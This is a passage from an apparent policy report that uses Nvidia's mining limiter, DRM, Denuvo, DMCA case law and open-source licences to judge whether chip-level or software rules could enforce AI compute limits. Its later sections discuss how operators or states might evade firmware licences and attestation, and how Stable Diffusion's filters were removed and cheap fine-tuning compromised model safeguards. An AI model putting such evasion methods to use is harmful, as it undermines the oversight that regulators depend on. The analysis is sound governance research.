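Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before its GeForce RTX 3060 card went on sale. In the company's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) wrote that the card's drivers would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50%. Nvidia would sell miners a separate product, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), which could not produce graphics.

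The first version of the limiter lasted less than three weeks. In March Nvidia sent developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of it, as Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The driver let the RTX 3060 mine at full speed in some configurations. Nvidia called the release inadvertent and withdrew it, but copies had already spread and would not expire. The damage was limited because industrial miners mostly used Linux and some of the driver's other checks still worked.

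Nvidia could repair the limiter only on new cards. RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 needed a newer driver, and TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reported that one of them mined at about 21 MH/s from the start in a test. The original version had started at about 40 MH/s and then slowed down. In late May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling confirmed in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people already owned would keep their full speed.

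By August, a mining program called NBMiner could restore about 70% of the original hash rate. Nvidia had cut the RTX 3060 Ti from about 60 to 30 MH/s, for example, and NBMiner could raise it to 41, according to RedShark News' *Crypto miners bypass Nvidia Lite Hash Rate limiters*. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion*, which covers Nvidia's August results, describes the recovery as recent, so the 50% limit had lasted less than three months on the wider range of cards.

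The mining company NiceHash announced a full unlock of the limiter in May 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* confirmed it on one card, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* relayed a similar result from another site. NiceHash's program ran only on Windows, but NBMiner offered a full unlock for Linux at almost the same time, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least*. A little later, NiceHash also recovered 90% of the speed of two recent cards with a revised limiter, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, as AleksandarK reported in *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs*.

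The limiter lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, four months after the full unlock, when Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining (the Merge). In October Nvidia released Windows and Linux drivers without the limiter. It did not list the change in its release notes, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) compared the old and new drivers by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with nearly the same algorithm.

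| Date | What changed | Card | Before (MH/s) | After (MH/s) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Partial recovery by NBMiner | RTX 3060 Ti | 30 | 41 | RedShark News |
| May 2022 | Full unlock by NiceHash | RTX 3080 Ti | 77 | 108–110 | Tom's Hardware |
| May 2022 | Full unlock by NiceHash | RTX 3080 Ti | 85–88 | 117 | PC Gamer |
| October 2022 | Nvidia's driver without the limiter | RTX 3080 Ti | 75 | Over 103 | PC Gamer |

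In the last three tests, the limited card ran at more than 70% of its full speed rather than half, probably because the testers' mining software had recovered part of the lost speed before the final unlock.

### What the driver did and what the firmware did

Before the launch, Nvidia described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. When a driver alone lifted the limit a few weeks later, TechPowerUp concluded that the limiter had been "purely driver based". Smith explains more convincingly that the card did check the driver's signature, which was valid because Nvidia had signed the driver itself. The check could block an altered driver, but not a genuine one that Nvidia had released by mistake.

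The driver seems to have recognised mining and slowed the card, while the firmware determined which drivers the card would accept. A new driver was enough to restore full speed when Nvidia removed the limiter, which supports this. On the revised RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, the firmware required driver version 466.71 or later, according to Smith's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (2021). Nvidia did not publish the design, but Smith made an educated guess in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) that it had permanently set one or two tiny fuses in the new RTX 3060 chips so that they would reject older firmware, which would have accepted the older drivers. If so, the fuses protected the firmware against rollback, and the firmware extended that protection to the driver.

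It fixed the March driver problem on new cards, but it did not stop the mining programs. NiceHash did not reveal how its unlock worked, so outsiders could not tell which part of the limiter had failed. Nvidia could have released a stricter driver, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that owners could keep their old one. A minimum driver version set in the firmware does not prevent this unless owners also install new firmware.

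Nvidia's driver was closed-source in 2021, but operators can now build its kernel driver from published source. A similar limit on today's data-centre GPUs would therefore have to be in the firmware, or in one of the closed parts of the driver with a check that nobody had replaced that part.

### Did more cards reach gamers?

Nvidia said it wanted to get more cards to gamers at better prices. According to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, more than 80% of the current-generation GeForce cards it shipped between May and July 2021 had the limiter. Its financial reports don't show who bought them. TechSpot thought the figure suggested that most cards had gone to gamers, but many miners bought limited cards too.

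The technology magazine PCMag interviewed several miners, and Notebookcheck's *Crypto miners reveal Nvidia's LHR solution* summarised the results in January 2022. One miner owned about 20 limited cards, and another had bought them because resellers had taken everything else. NiceHash said the limiter "did not discourage miners at all". A few interviews can't show how many other miners avoided the cards, and NiceHash had an interest in playing down the limiter's effect because its business depends on mining.

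However, the arithmetic supports the miners' account. Smith estimated in March 2021 that an RTX 3060 without the limiter could make a profit of about $5 a day. At its list price of $329, the card would pay for itself in about 66 days. At half speed it would take at least 132 days, which might still be worthwhile for a miner who expected the boom to last a year. Most buyers paid more than the list price, so their cards would have taken longer to pay for themselves.

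After the partial recovery, the best limited cards were more attractive to miners than cheaper cards with no limit. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* lists unrestricted speeds of 98 MH/s for the RTX 3080 and 62 MH/s for the RTX 3070. At 70% of full speed, the RTX 3080 would reach about 69 MH/s, which is still faster than an unrestricted RTX 3070.

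Nvidia's mining cards, sold as CMP, did not draw miners away from GeForce for long. The fastest model in AnandTech's list reached 86 MH/s at 320 watts, while an unrestricted RTX 3080 reached 98 MH/s at 224 watts. Nvidia had forecast CMP sales of $400 million for the quarter from May to July 2021, but sold $266 million. Sales fell to $105 million the next quarter and $24 million the quarter after, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

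Prices give little sign that the limiter worked. The consulting firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators took about 700,000 graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021, a quarter of all those shipped, before most models had the limiter. It inferred this from an unusual change in the ratio of graphics cards to PCs sold, and said the shortage of parts made its model less precise. Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021) reported that by the middle of the year, cards from both Nvidia and AMD were still sold out and resold for two to three and a half times their list price. AMD had not limited mining, so if the limiter helped Nvidia's customers, the effect was too small to stand out. But most models with the limiter had been on sale for only a few weeks, and the pandemic had also disrupted factories and raised the cost of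 components.

Prices fell in 2022, just as the limiter was failing. In May, Tom's Hardware found some cards at or below list price, and calculated that even a fully unlocked RTX 3080 Ti would earn only about $3.50 a day and take nearly a year to pay for itself. But Mann (2022), in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, wrote that high-end cards were only just returning to list price. Both accounts suggest that the profitability of mining affected the market far more than the limiter did. According to DigitalMoneyBox's *Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate Tech to Stop Crypto Miners 'Was Pointless'*, total mining on the Ethereum network was at a record high eight months after the wider range of limited cards arrived, although that total includes AMD cards and older Nvidia ones.

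Nvidia probably didn't know how well the limiter worked. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, credited the limited cards with easing the shortage for gamers, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Yet in early 2022 Nvidia told investors that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022) that during an earlier boom, in 2017, the company could not track which gaming cards miners had bought, though its staff estimated that mining was a significant cause of its growth. Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle the charge that it had not told investors about mining's role in that growth.

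The limiter may well have deterred some miners in the summer of 2021, when it worked best, but there is no public evidence of a large effect. Nvidia imposed it without any logging that could have measured its results.

### Data centres, virtual machines and video

Nvidia has restricted its consumer cards in other ways, mainly to protect sales of its more expensive professional products. In late 2017 it added a term to the licence for its GeForce driver that prohibited use in data centres. The term made an exception for blockchain processing, so at that time Nvidia permitted data-centre use for mining but not for AI. The driver did not enforce the ban, and the cards still worked normally in data centres. Large cloud companies generally rent out Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, but some smaller companies openly rent out GeForce cards.

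For years, Nvidia's driver also blocked GeForce cards from starting inside virtual machines, although many hobbyists managed to use them anyway. In March 2021, the same month as its mistake with the mining limiter, Nvidia began to support GeForce cards in Windows virtual machines.

The driver also caps the number of videos that a consumer card can encode at once, which matters to people who run streaming servers. An unofficial patch that removes the cap has been public for years. Nvidia has kept the cap but raised it in stages, from two videos to eight between 2020 and 2024.

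These restrictions probably served Nvidia's purpose even though hobbyists could get around them. A hobbyist who evaded the encoding cap was unlikely to buy a professional card anyway, while a large company needs support from Nvidia and has lawyers who read licences. A rule that some people evade can still be good enough if the most important customers obey it. An AI safety rule could work in the same way for careless or law-abiding companies, but it would not be enough where a single violation would be a disaster.

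### How far the comparison with AI rules holds

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise because it consisted almost entirely of reading from random places in memory, and its speed depended on how quickly the memory could deliver data. Smith noted that this looked quite different from games and even from other kinds of computing, and he had not seen the limiter slow anything else down. The limiter affected only a few similar currencies, and miners could work on others at full speed. Rules about AI training would have to make much finer distinctions, because permitted and forbidden training runs rely on the same matrix multiplications. AI developers can also change their methods more freely than miners can change Ethereum's algorithm.

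Petrie expected his firmware licence to be simpler to build than the mining limiter because it would not need to distinguish between workloads, but that would not necessarily make it harder to defeat. He warned that a flawed release could undermine a licence, and Nvidia made that kind of mistake in March 2021. Nvidia fixed its limiter by changing the cards it had not yet sold, but a regulator would also need to fix the chips already in data centres.

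Defeating the limiter was worth little per card but a lot in total. Each limited card lost its owner half of $5 a day, or $2.50, so the owners of 100,000 such cards were losing about $250,000 a day between them. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) cites a report that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs during the boom. One team of programmers could unlock the cards for every miner, because each miner only had to download the result. The mining unlock was therefore a cheap attack that worked on thousands of chips, which Petrie considers the most important kind to prevent. The reward for defeating an AI licence would be greater, since an unlicensed chip would do no work at all and a data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars.

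Miners were also numerous and had no reason to hide. RedShark News cites an estimate of around 16,400 Ethereum miners, which is hard to reconcile with 700,000 cards in one quarter unless the typical buyer was a sizeable business or a reseller. Miners broke no law by removing the limit, and they discussed it freely with reporters. The programmers advertised their unlocks, and at least one supposed unlock was malware. By contrast, very few companies could run a frontier training job, and a legal duty would give them far more to lose. They would also hesitate to run an anonymous program on thousands of expensive machines. This is reassuring about established AI companies, but less so about smugglers and governments. A government that found a bypass would probably keep it secret, so the manufacturer might never learn that there was something to fix.

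Attackers can also target the manufacturer's own secrets. In early 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ threatened to publish a way round the limiter unless Nvidia met its demands, according to PC Gamer. The group does not seem to have carried out the threat, but an AI licence would give criminals and foreign intelligence services a stronger reason to try to steal such secrets.

Nvidia had commercial reasons to limit mining on its gaming cards. Demand exceeded supply, so gamers would buy almost any card that a miner turned down. The SEC found that as early as 2017 Nvidia's senior managers wanted to profit from miners while protecting the supply of cards for gamers. Smith added that CMP cards sold at higher prices, and that miners, who had dumped used GeForce cards on the market in 2018, would have fewer to dump when this boom ended.

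Nvidia had a strong incentive to make the mining limiter work, but it still released the wrong driver within three weeks. An AI safety rule, by contrast, would restrict the customers who now bring in most of Nvidia's revenue. Petrie suggests that manufacturers might accept licensing if it allowed them to sell chips that export controls would otherwise block. He also wants independent auditors and researchers to test the firmware, because a manufacturer would prefer to limit its own costs and its customers' inconvenience.

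A voluntary limit also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. When Nvidia dropped the mining limiter, a Reddit user broke the news after noticing that an RTX 3080 Ti had sped up. A regulator that relied on a limit in Nvidia's driver would need to test each new release itself.

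## What does copy protection teach about restrictions on machines people own?

Nvidia's mining limiter lasted less than two years, but film studios, record companies and game publishers have been trying for decades to restrict machines their customers own, using digital rights management (DRM). A typical DRM system encrypts a film and gives the customer's player a key, with rules about when the player may use it.

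Two people who exchange encrypted messages both want to keep outsiders from reading them. DRM, however, has to restrain the customer, who also needs the key to watch the film. The customer has the player, the software and the film, and can examine all three at leisure. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) quotes two of Microsoft's "immutable laws" of security: someone with unrestricted physical access to a computer can take it over, and a computer is only as secure as its administrator is trustworthy. An AI company with its own data centre has physical access to its machines and also administers them.

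### Why one breach can serve everyone

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees, gives the best-known explanation of why DRM fails. They used "darknet" to mean every way of sharing copies, from friends swapping discs to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some buyers of any widely sold work will get it in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. If a film sells a million copies and one buyer in 100,000 can break its protection, ten buyers can do it, but only one needs to because everyone else can download the result.

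Tools for breaking the protection spread in the same way. Biddle and colleagues call a system vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere" if a method that breaks the protection on one device also works on all others of the same type. Most commercial systems in 2002 had this weakness. Petrie's firmware licence would only partly have it, because owners could not share licences but could share a way around flawed firmware.

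Biddle and colleagues also considered proposals to make computers check films for a hidden mark and refuse to play marked films without permission. They thought a software detector would be "largely meaningless", because users could replace it even if it was part of the operating system. They expected attackers to defeat a hardware detector within days, while customers would expect to keep the hardware for years. Manufacturers would also be unlikely to include a detector unless a law required it, because it would make a device less useful to its buyer than a rival device without one. AI rules face the same commercial problem.

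This argument concerns goods sold to thousands or millions of nearly anonymous people, and Biddle and colleagues explicitly exclude industrial and military secrets. They thought even weak protection could be highly effective if copies stayed within small, isolated groups. The companies able to run the largest AI training jobs are few and compete with one another, so one that found a way around a rule would have little reason to share it.

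### DVDs, music discs and streaming

DVDs were encrypted to stop people copying them. In 1999 a program that removed the encryption appeared on the internet. The code spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, according to Biddle and colleagues, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. American courts later had to decide whether publishing the code was protected speech.

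Yet DVDs sold far better than the industry had expected. Biddle and colleagues thought that in 2002 only very determined or price-sensitive people would download a film they could rent for a few dollars. The protection had failed technically, but for most customers, paying was still less trouble than copying. A safety rule could also survive a known bypass if complying with it was easy. Long waits for licences would weaken the rule by giving honest operators a reason to look for the bypass.

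Sony BMG's music discs show how a restriction can harm the people it restricts. In 2005 the record company put copy-protection software on 52 albums and sold more than 2.1 million discs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Antipiracy software opens door to electronic intruders*. Security researchers found that the software left customers' computers open to viruses, and Sony BMG recalled the discs that November. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, charged that the software had installed itself without consent, concealed its presence and monitored what people listened to. "Consumers' computers belong to them," the agency's chairman said. Under a settlement announced in January 2007, Sony BMG agreed to exchange the discs and pay customers up to $150 for damage they did to their computers while trying to remove the software.

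An AI rule in a GPU's kernel driver could do similar damage, since the driver runs with the highest privileges on the host. A security flaw in it might expose thousands of data centres at once. The settlement still allowed Sony BMG to require customers to install copy-protection software before using a disc, as long as the packaging disclosed this, the customer agreed and the software was reasonably easy to remove. A chipmaker could also disclose a safety rule, but it could not let customers remove the rule if compliance was compulsory.

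Video streaming services commonly send their sharpest picture only to devices that decrypt it in protected hardware, and a lower-quality one to devices that rely on software. Someone who breaks the software protection therefore gets the less valuable copy. A regulator could similarly grant large computing allowances only to chips with strong hardware protection, and smaller ones to older chips.

### A console that held for twelve years

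Hardware has sometimes protected restrictions for much longer. Microsoft released the Xbox One game console in November 2013, and for years it ran only games that Microsoft had approved and signed. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) compares the engineers' task to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory, because a console, unlike a PC, has to be secure against its owner.

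Chen (2019), one of the Xbox One's security engineers, said in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that people had modified every previous console to play pirated games. The Xbox One had by then gone almost six years without a major hack. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026) says that the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first one at a conference in March 2026. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) notes that this took more than 12 years.

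Microsoft had planned for parts of the Xbox One's system to fail. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes layers of software that were protected separately, with keys that changed over time, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games. The exception was a small start-up program built permanently into the chip, which Microsoft kept as simple as possible because no update could repair it. An AI chip's root of trust has the same limitation.

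A lock that lasted 12 years would easily outlast an AI chip's useful life in frontier training. But the Xbox One had advantages that an AI chip lacks. Microsoft could approve every game before it went on sale, whereas AI developers write new programs every day and expect their chips to run them immediately. This difference matters less for Petrie's licence, which limits only running time. People may also have had fairly little incentive to attack the console, because many of its games were easier to pirate on PCs.

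### What a few weeks' delay is worth

Some publishers buy protection that they expect to fail. Denuvo, an Austrian company, sells software that makes PC games harder to modify, and pirates have eventually removed it from many games. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated what delaying the pirates was worth. He studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. He used player reviews and player counts in place of sales figures, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

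According to the summary in WN Hub's *Study* (2024), a game that pirates cracked in its first week earned about 20% less in total than it would have with its protection intact. The loss was 5% if the crack came after six weeks, and almost nothing after twelve. A game that would otherwise have earned $10 million would therefore lose about $1.5 million less if it was cracked after six weeks instead of in the first week. heise online's *Games* reports an average loss of 15% over the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%. The lower average probably includes games whose protection lasted several weeks.

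Volckmann found no link between how quickly pirates cracked a game and its price or ratings. This suggests that the quickly cracked games were not just worse or more expensive, which makes his comparison more convincing. But every game in the sample had Denuvo, so he measured the cost of losing the protection rather than the benefit of buying it. That benefit also depends on Denuvo's fees and on how many customers refuse to buy protected games. Volckmann saw little reason to keep the protection for more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

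Copy protection that only delays cracking is still useful for games because they earn most of their money soon after release. AI chips stay useful for years, so a usage limit that lasted twelve weeks would achieve very little. A dangerous model trained a year after a rule took effect could also do as much harm as one trained on the first day, unless governments and companies had used the year to prepare.

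The delay Denuvo provides may also be disappearing. In late 2025 pirates developed a more general bypass, and by April 2026 it reportedly worked for practically all single-player games (Fontana, *Denuvo cracked*, 2026). Some players still won't use the bypass because it would give a hacker's program deep access to their computers (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). Volckmann's data end in 2022, so they can't show what the protection is worth now.

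### Can the law protect the lock?

Companies also rely on laws against breaking their protection. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, generally prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains. It also prohibits supplying others with tools for doing so. The ban on tools targets the "break once, break everywhere" problem, because stopping one skilled programmer from sharing a tool could stop thousands of users from bypassing the protection.

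To enforce the law against a programmer who cracks copy protection, a company first has to find them. In September 2026 Denuvo used the DMCA to sue an unknown person called voices38 over cracks for 26 games. It asked a federal court in California for damages and an order that would also cover future games. The court let Denuvo request account details from Reddit, Discord and Valve, which owns Steam. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that Reddit refused and the other two had nothing that identified the person. In late November, with voices38 still releasing cracks, Denuvo asked for more time, until 15 March, to search elsewhere.

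Section 1201 has permanent exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress adds temporary ones every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. In October 2024 the Librarian adopted more than two dozen, including one that lets people bypass locks to repair medical equipment. The next set would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The temporary exemptions cover the act of bypassing a lock but not the ban on supplying tools. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, complains that this leaves it unclear how much help a third party may give. A hospital might have the right to bypass a lock but struggle to find anyone who could sell it the tools without legal risk.

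Section 1201 probably would not cover a safety rule that protects no copyrighted work. In the closest precedent, Chamberlain, which made garage door openers, sued Skylink for selling a remote control that worked with them. Chamberlain argued that its openers contained copyrighted software and that Skylink's remote bypassed the software's access controls, according to Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Addresses Controversial Issue in DMCA*. Skylink had not copied the software, and in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled in its favor. Kerr's *Federal Circuit on the DMCA* quotes the court's conclusion that the law bars only access with "a reasonable relationship" to the protections that copyright otherwise provides. That year, another appeals court ruled against the printer maker Lexmark in a dispute over a chip that let other companies' toner cartridges work in its printers.

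An operator who evades a usage limit wants the GPU's computing power, much as Skylink's customers wanted to open their garages. Under the Chamberlain ruling, Section 1201 would probably not apply, even though the firmware containing the limit is copyrighted. The result might differ in California, where Nvidia is based. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard*, a 2010 case about the game World of Warcraft, the federal appeals court for that region declined to require a link between bypassing a lock and infringing copyright.

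In 2024 the Copyright Office also refused a Section 1201 exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. One of its officials said the decision did not reflect on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

Lawmakers who want to punish the removal of a compute limit would therefore do better to write a separate prohibition. It would need to allow repairs and security research from the start, because a broad ban could outlaw the independent tests of licensing firmware that Petrie wants.

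### Copying a film and training a model

Once somebody has made an unprotected copy of a film, others can download and copy it with almost no effort and without breaking any protection themselves. An operator who gets round a compute rule, by contrast, still has to run the computation. The bypass may be as easy to copy as a film, but the operator has to apply it to every chip and keep it working until the job is finished.

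The frontier training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations discussed earlier would need about 38,000 H100s for 90 days. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, the chips would cost $950 million. The operator would also need buildings, electricity and technicians, all of which are harder to hide than a downloaded film.

Altering more machines also makes discovery more likely. Suppose each altered chip had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the operator, for instance through a failed attestation or a faulty part returned to the manufacturer. An operator who altered one chip would almost certainly escape notice, but if the operator altered 38,000, the verifier could expect about 38 warnings.

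Employees could also report the bypass. If 50 people knew about it and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. The real figure could be much lower, since managers could choose loyal staff or tell only a few people what the altered software does. Employees also need someone to report to and some protection from retaliation.

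Scale helps the regulator in some ways, but it also lets the operator tolerate a bypass that sometimes fails. If a bypass failed on one chip in twenty, the operator would lose only 5% of its computing power. The run would stop only if the rule held on most of the chips or a warning reached someone who could intervene within the 90 days.

A trained model is much more like a film than a training run is, because it is a file. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. It fits on an ordinary portable drive and could run on four H100s. If its developer publishes it or a thief leaks it, each copy costs almost nothing. The proposal to make Nvidia's driver reject models without a safety certificate would therefore face much the same problem as DRM, while a limit on large training runs would not.

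### Hobbyists, companies and states

The lessons of DRM apply most directly to hobbyists, who may have only one or two GPUs, no colleagues who could report a violation and little to fear from a lawsuit. A rule against hobbyists running a published model would probably fail as soon as one competent programmer released a bypass. But hobbyists cannot train a frontier model on their own machines, so a rule about large training runs need not cover them.

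Companies are easier to restrain than individuals, even with imperfect software. Biddle and colleagues thought piracy threatened sales to companies less than sales to consumers, because companies mostly try to obey the law and will police their own networks. When employees set up file-sharing machines without their managers' knowledge, a legal threat usually got the machines removed. A licence check in firmware could similarly stop a team from starting an unapproved training run without management's knowledge.

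This evidence is weaker when a company's managers want to break the rule. A company that pirates office software saves a modest sum, while an AI developer might gain billions of dollars by finishing a model before its competitors. The risk of discovery and the size of the penalty would matter more than how hard the restriction is to bypass. A company that expected only a small fine might treat it as a business cost.

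Few of the reassuring differences apply to a state. A government can afford the machines, keep the project secret and punish employees who talk, and foreign courts have little power over it. The Xbox One's long resistance to hacking is also weak evidence about what a state could do, because its known attackers were mainly hobbyists and independent researchers. An intelligence service could buy better equipment or recruit someone from the manufacturer. The state would need the bypass to work only in its own data centres, and only until its model was trained.

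## Can a rule survive in code that anyone may change?

A rule in open code lasts only where operators have a reason to keep it, such as convenience or a legal duty. An operator who wants a logging rule out of PyTorch can delete it from the source code, and PyTorch's licence expressly permits this. A games pirate, by contrast, has to defeat a publisher's protection and risks a lawsuit.

### What the open licences allow

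PyTorch has a BSD-style licence, JAX and XLA use the Apache License 2.0, and Triton uses the MIT licence. All three licences let anyone use, change and sell the software for any purpose. Their conditions mostly concern credit. People who pass on a copy of PyTorch must keep its copyright notice and may not use its contributors' names to endorse their own product. The Apache licence also requires people who pass on a changed copy to mark the files they changed, and it ends the patent licence of anyone who files a patent suit over the software.

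These notice requirements apply only when somebody distributes the software. A company that edits PyTorch for its own data centre doesn't have to publish the changes or tell anyone about them. Even the stricter copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, generally don't cover private changes. A verifier therefore can't rely on the licence to learn that someone has removed a rule.

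PyTorch's maintainers could license future releases on terms that forbid users to remove a safety rule, but PyTorch would then no longer be open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the standard reference, requires a licence to allow modified versions, on the grounds that software can't evolve quickly unless people can experiment with it and share the results. It also forbids discrimination against any person, group or field of work. The stated reason is that a project gains most when the widest range of people, including businesses, can contribute. Genetic research is one of its examples of a field that a licence can't exclude, so a licence that prohibited training models on biological data wouldn't meet the definition.

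The Definition does allow a licence to require that modified versions carry a different name or version number, which would at least stop an honest distributor from presenting an altered PyTorch as the original. A licence may also remind users that export laws apply to them, as long as it does not make those laws licence terms.

### Licences that restrict use

Some AI developers have given up the open-source label. "Responsible AI" licences, often called RAIL, let people download and modify a model but prohibit certain uses. The licence for the first public version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, bans exploiting children, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime, among other things. Anyone who passes on a modified version must impose the same restrictions on its recipients.

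*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff et al., 2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories that had licences restricting how the work may be used at the end of 2023. Many of these repositories probably hold adapted copies of a few popular models, so far fewer developers may have deliberately chosen the restrictions.

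There is far less evidence of enforcement, and no well-known court case has tested a RAIL licence's use restrictions. American courts sometimes enforce open licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about model-train software, a federal appeals court held that someone who ignored an open licence's conditions on credit and marking changes could be liable for copyright infringement. Restrictions on use are harder to enforce. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the World of Warcraft case, a court decided that players who broke the game's ban on bots had breached a contract but not infringed copyright. A developer that gives its model away would struggle to prove a loss from such a breach, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights at all.

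Stable Diffusion's licence reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely, but a developer has no practical way to do this to a file on somebody else's computer. Like a rule that users can remove from code, such licences mainly restrain people who are willing to comply.

### What a fork costs

Anyone can fork PyTorch in minutes by copying its source code. Most of the work comes later, because the official version keeps changing and the fork's maintainers must either merge each new release or do without its improvements and security fixes. Suppose an operator removes one small logging rule, PyTorch releases a new version every two months, and an engineer needs two days to repeat the change and test the result. Maintaining the fork would take 12 working days a year. A rule spread across hundreds of files would take more work to remove, but it would also make more work for everyone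 who maintains the official code.

Large developers already maintain modified versions of shared AI software for reasons unrelated to safety rules. AMD keeps its own version of PyTorch for its chips, and Microsoft modified Nvidia's Megatron-LM training library to produce Megatron-DeepSpeed. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in April 2025 that the program it used to run its models had begun more than a year earlier as a fork of vLLM, an open-source project. DeepSeek had since changed the program so heavily that it decided not to publish all of it, partly because it lacked the staff to maintain a public version. For a company like this, removing a safety rule would add little to the work it already does.

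A fork can also attract powerful supporters if users dislike a change. The company behind Redis, a widely used database, moved it to a more restrictive licence in March 2024. About a week later the Linux Foundation launched a fork called Valkey, with backing from Amazon, Google and Oracle. If PyTorch adopted a rule that large companies found costly, they could jointly fund a version without it.

Most users still accept the official version's behavior. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, sends usage data to the company by default. Its source code is open, and a volunteer project called VSCodium publishes a version with this reporting turned off. Yet about 74% of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2024 survey used Microsoft's editor, while VSCodium has remained niche. Habit is part of the reason, but Microsoft also reserves its official extension store for its own products, which makes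 VSCodium less convenient. PyTorch's maintainers could similarly attach useful services to the official version.

A safety rule set as a default in PyTorch would reach students, small companies and most university groups. It would constrain frontier laboratories least, because they already edit their software and have the engineers to maintain a fork.

### Stable Diffusion's removable safeguards

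When Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the open reference code that came with the model included two safeguards. A filter checked each finished image for sexual content and withheld those it flagged. The program also added an invisible watermark that let software recognise the image as machine-made.

Both safeguards ran outside the model, in code that users could edit, and volunteers soon published versions without the filter. The filter was also narrow. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando et al., 2022) found that it ignored violence and gore. Better documentation might have helped well-meaning developers improve the filter, but it would not have made the filter harder to remove.

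Stability AI then tried to put the restriction into the model by removing explicit images from the training data for version 2.0, released that November. Users complained that the results were worse, and many stayed with the older model. A few weeks later, the company loosened the data filter for version 2.1. A developer can't make people replace an unrestricted version they have already downloaded.

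Further training can also undermine restrictions inside a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised the safeguards of language models. California instead regulates the companies that supply and host the software.

### California's response

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of image, video and audio generators to embed a hidden marking in what their systems produce. The marking, which the Act calls a latent disclosure, must contain a unique identifier and identify the developer, the system and its version, and the time of creation. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) points out that the Act does not cover AI-generated text.

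The original rules took effect on 2 August 2026 and relied on the developer's licence. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, the developer's contract had to require licensees to preserve the system's ability to add the marking. If the developer learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

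That approach fitted badly with open-source software. A contract that forbids the removal of a function conflicts with the right to modify the code, and the Apache licence describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. The rule lasted less than two months. On 30 September California enacted SB 1000, which replaced it immediately. The text published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026) sets out a different procedure:

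1. When a developer licenses its system to someone, it must tell the licensee about the Act's requirements.
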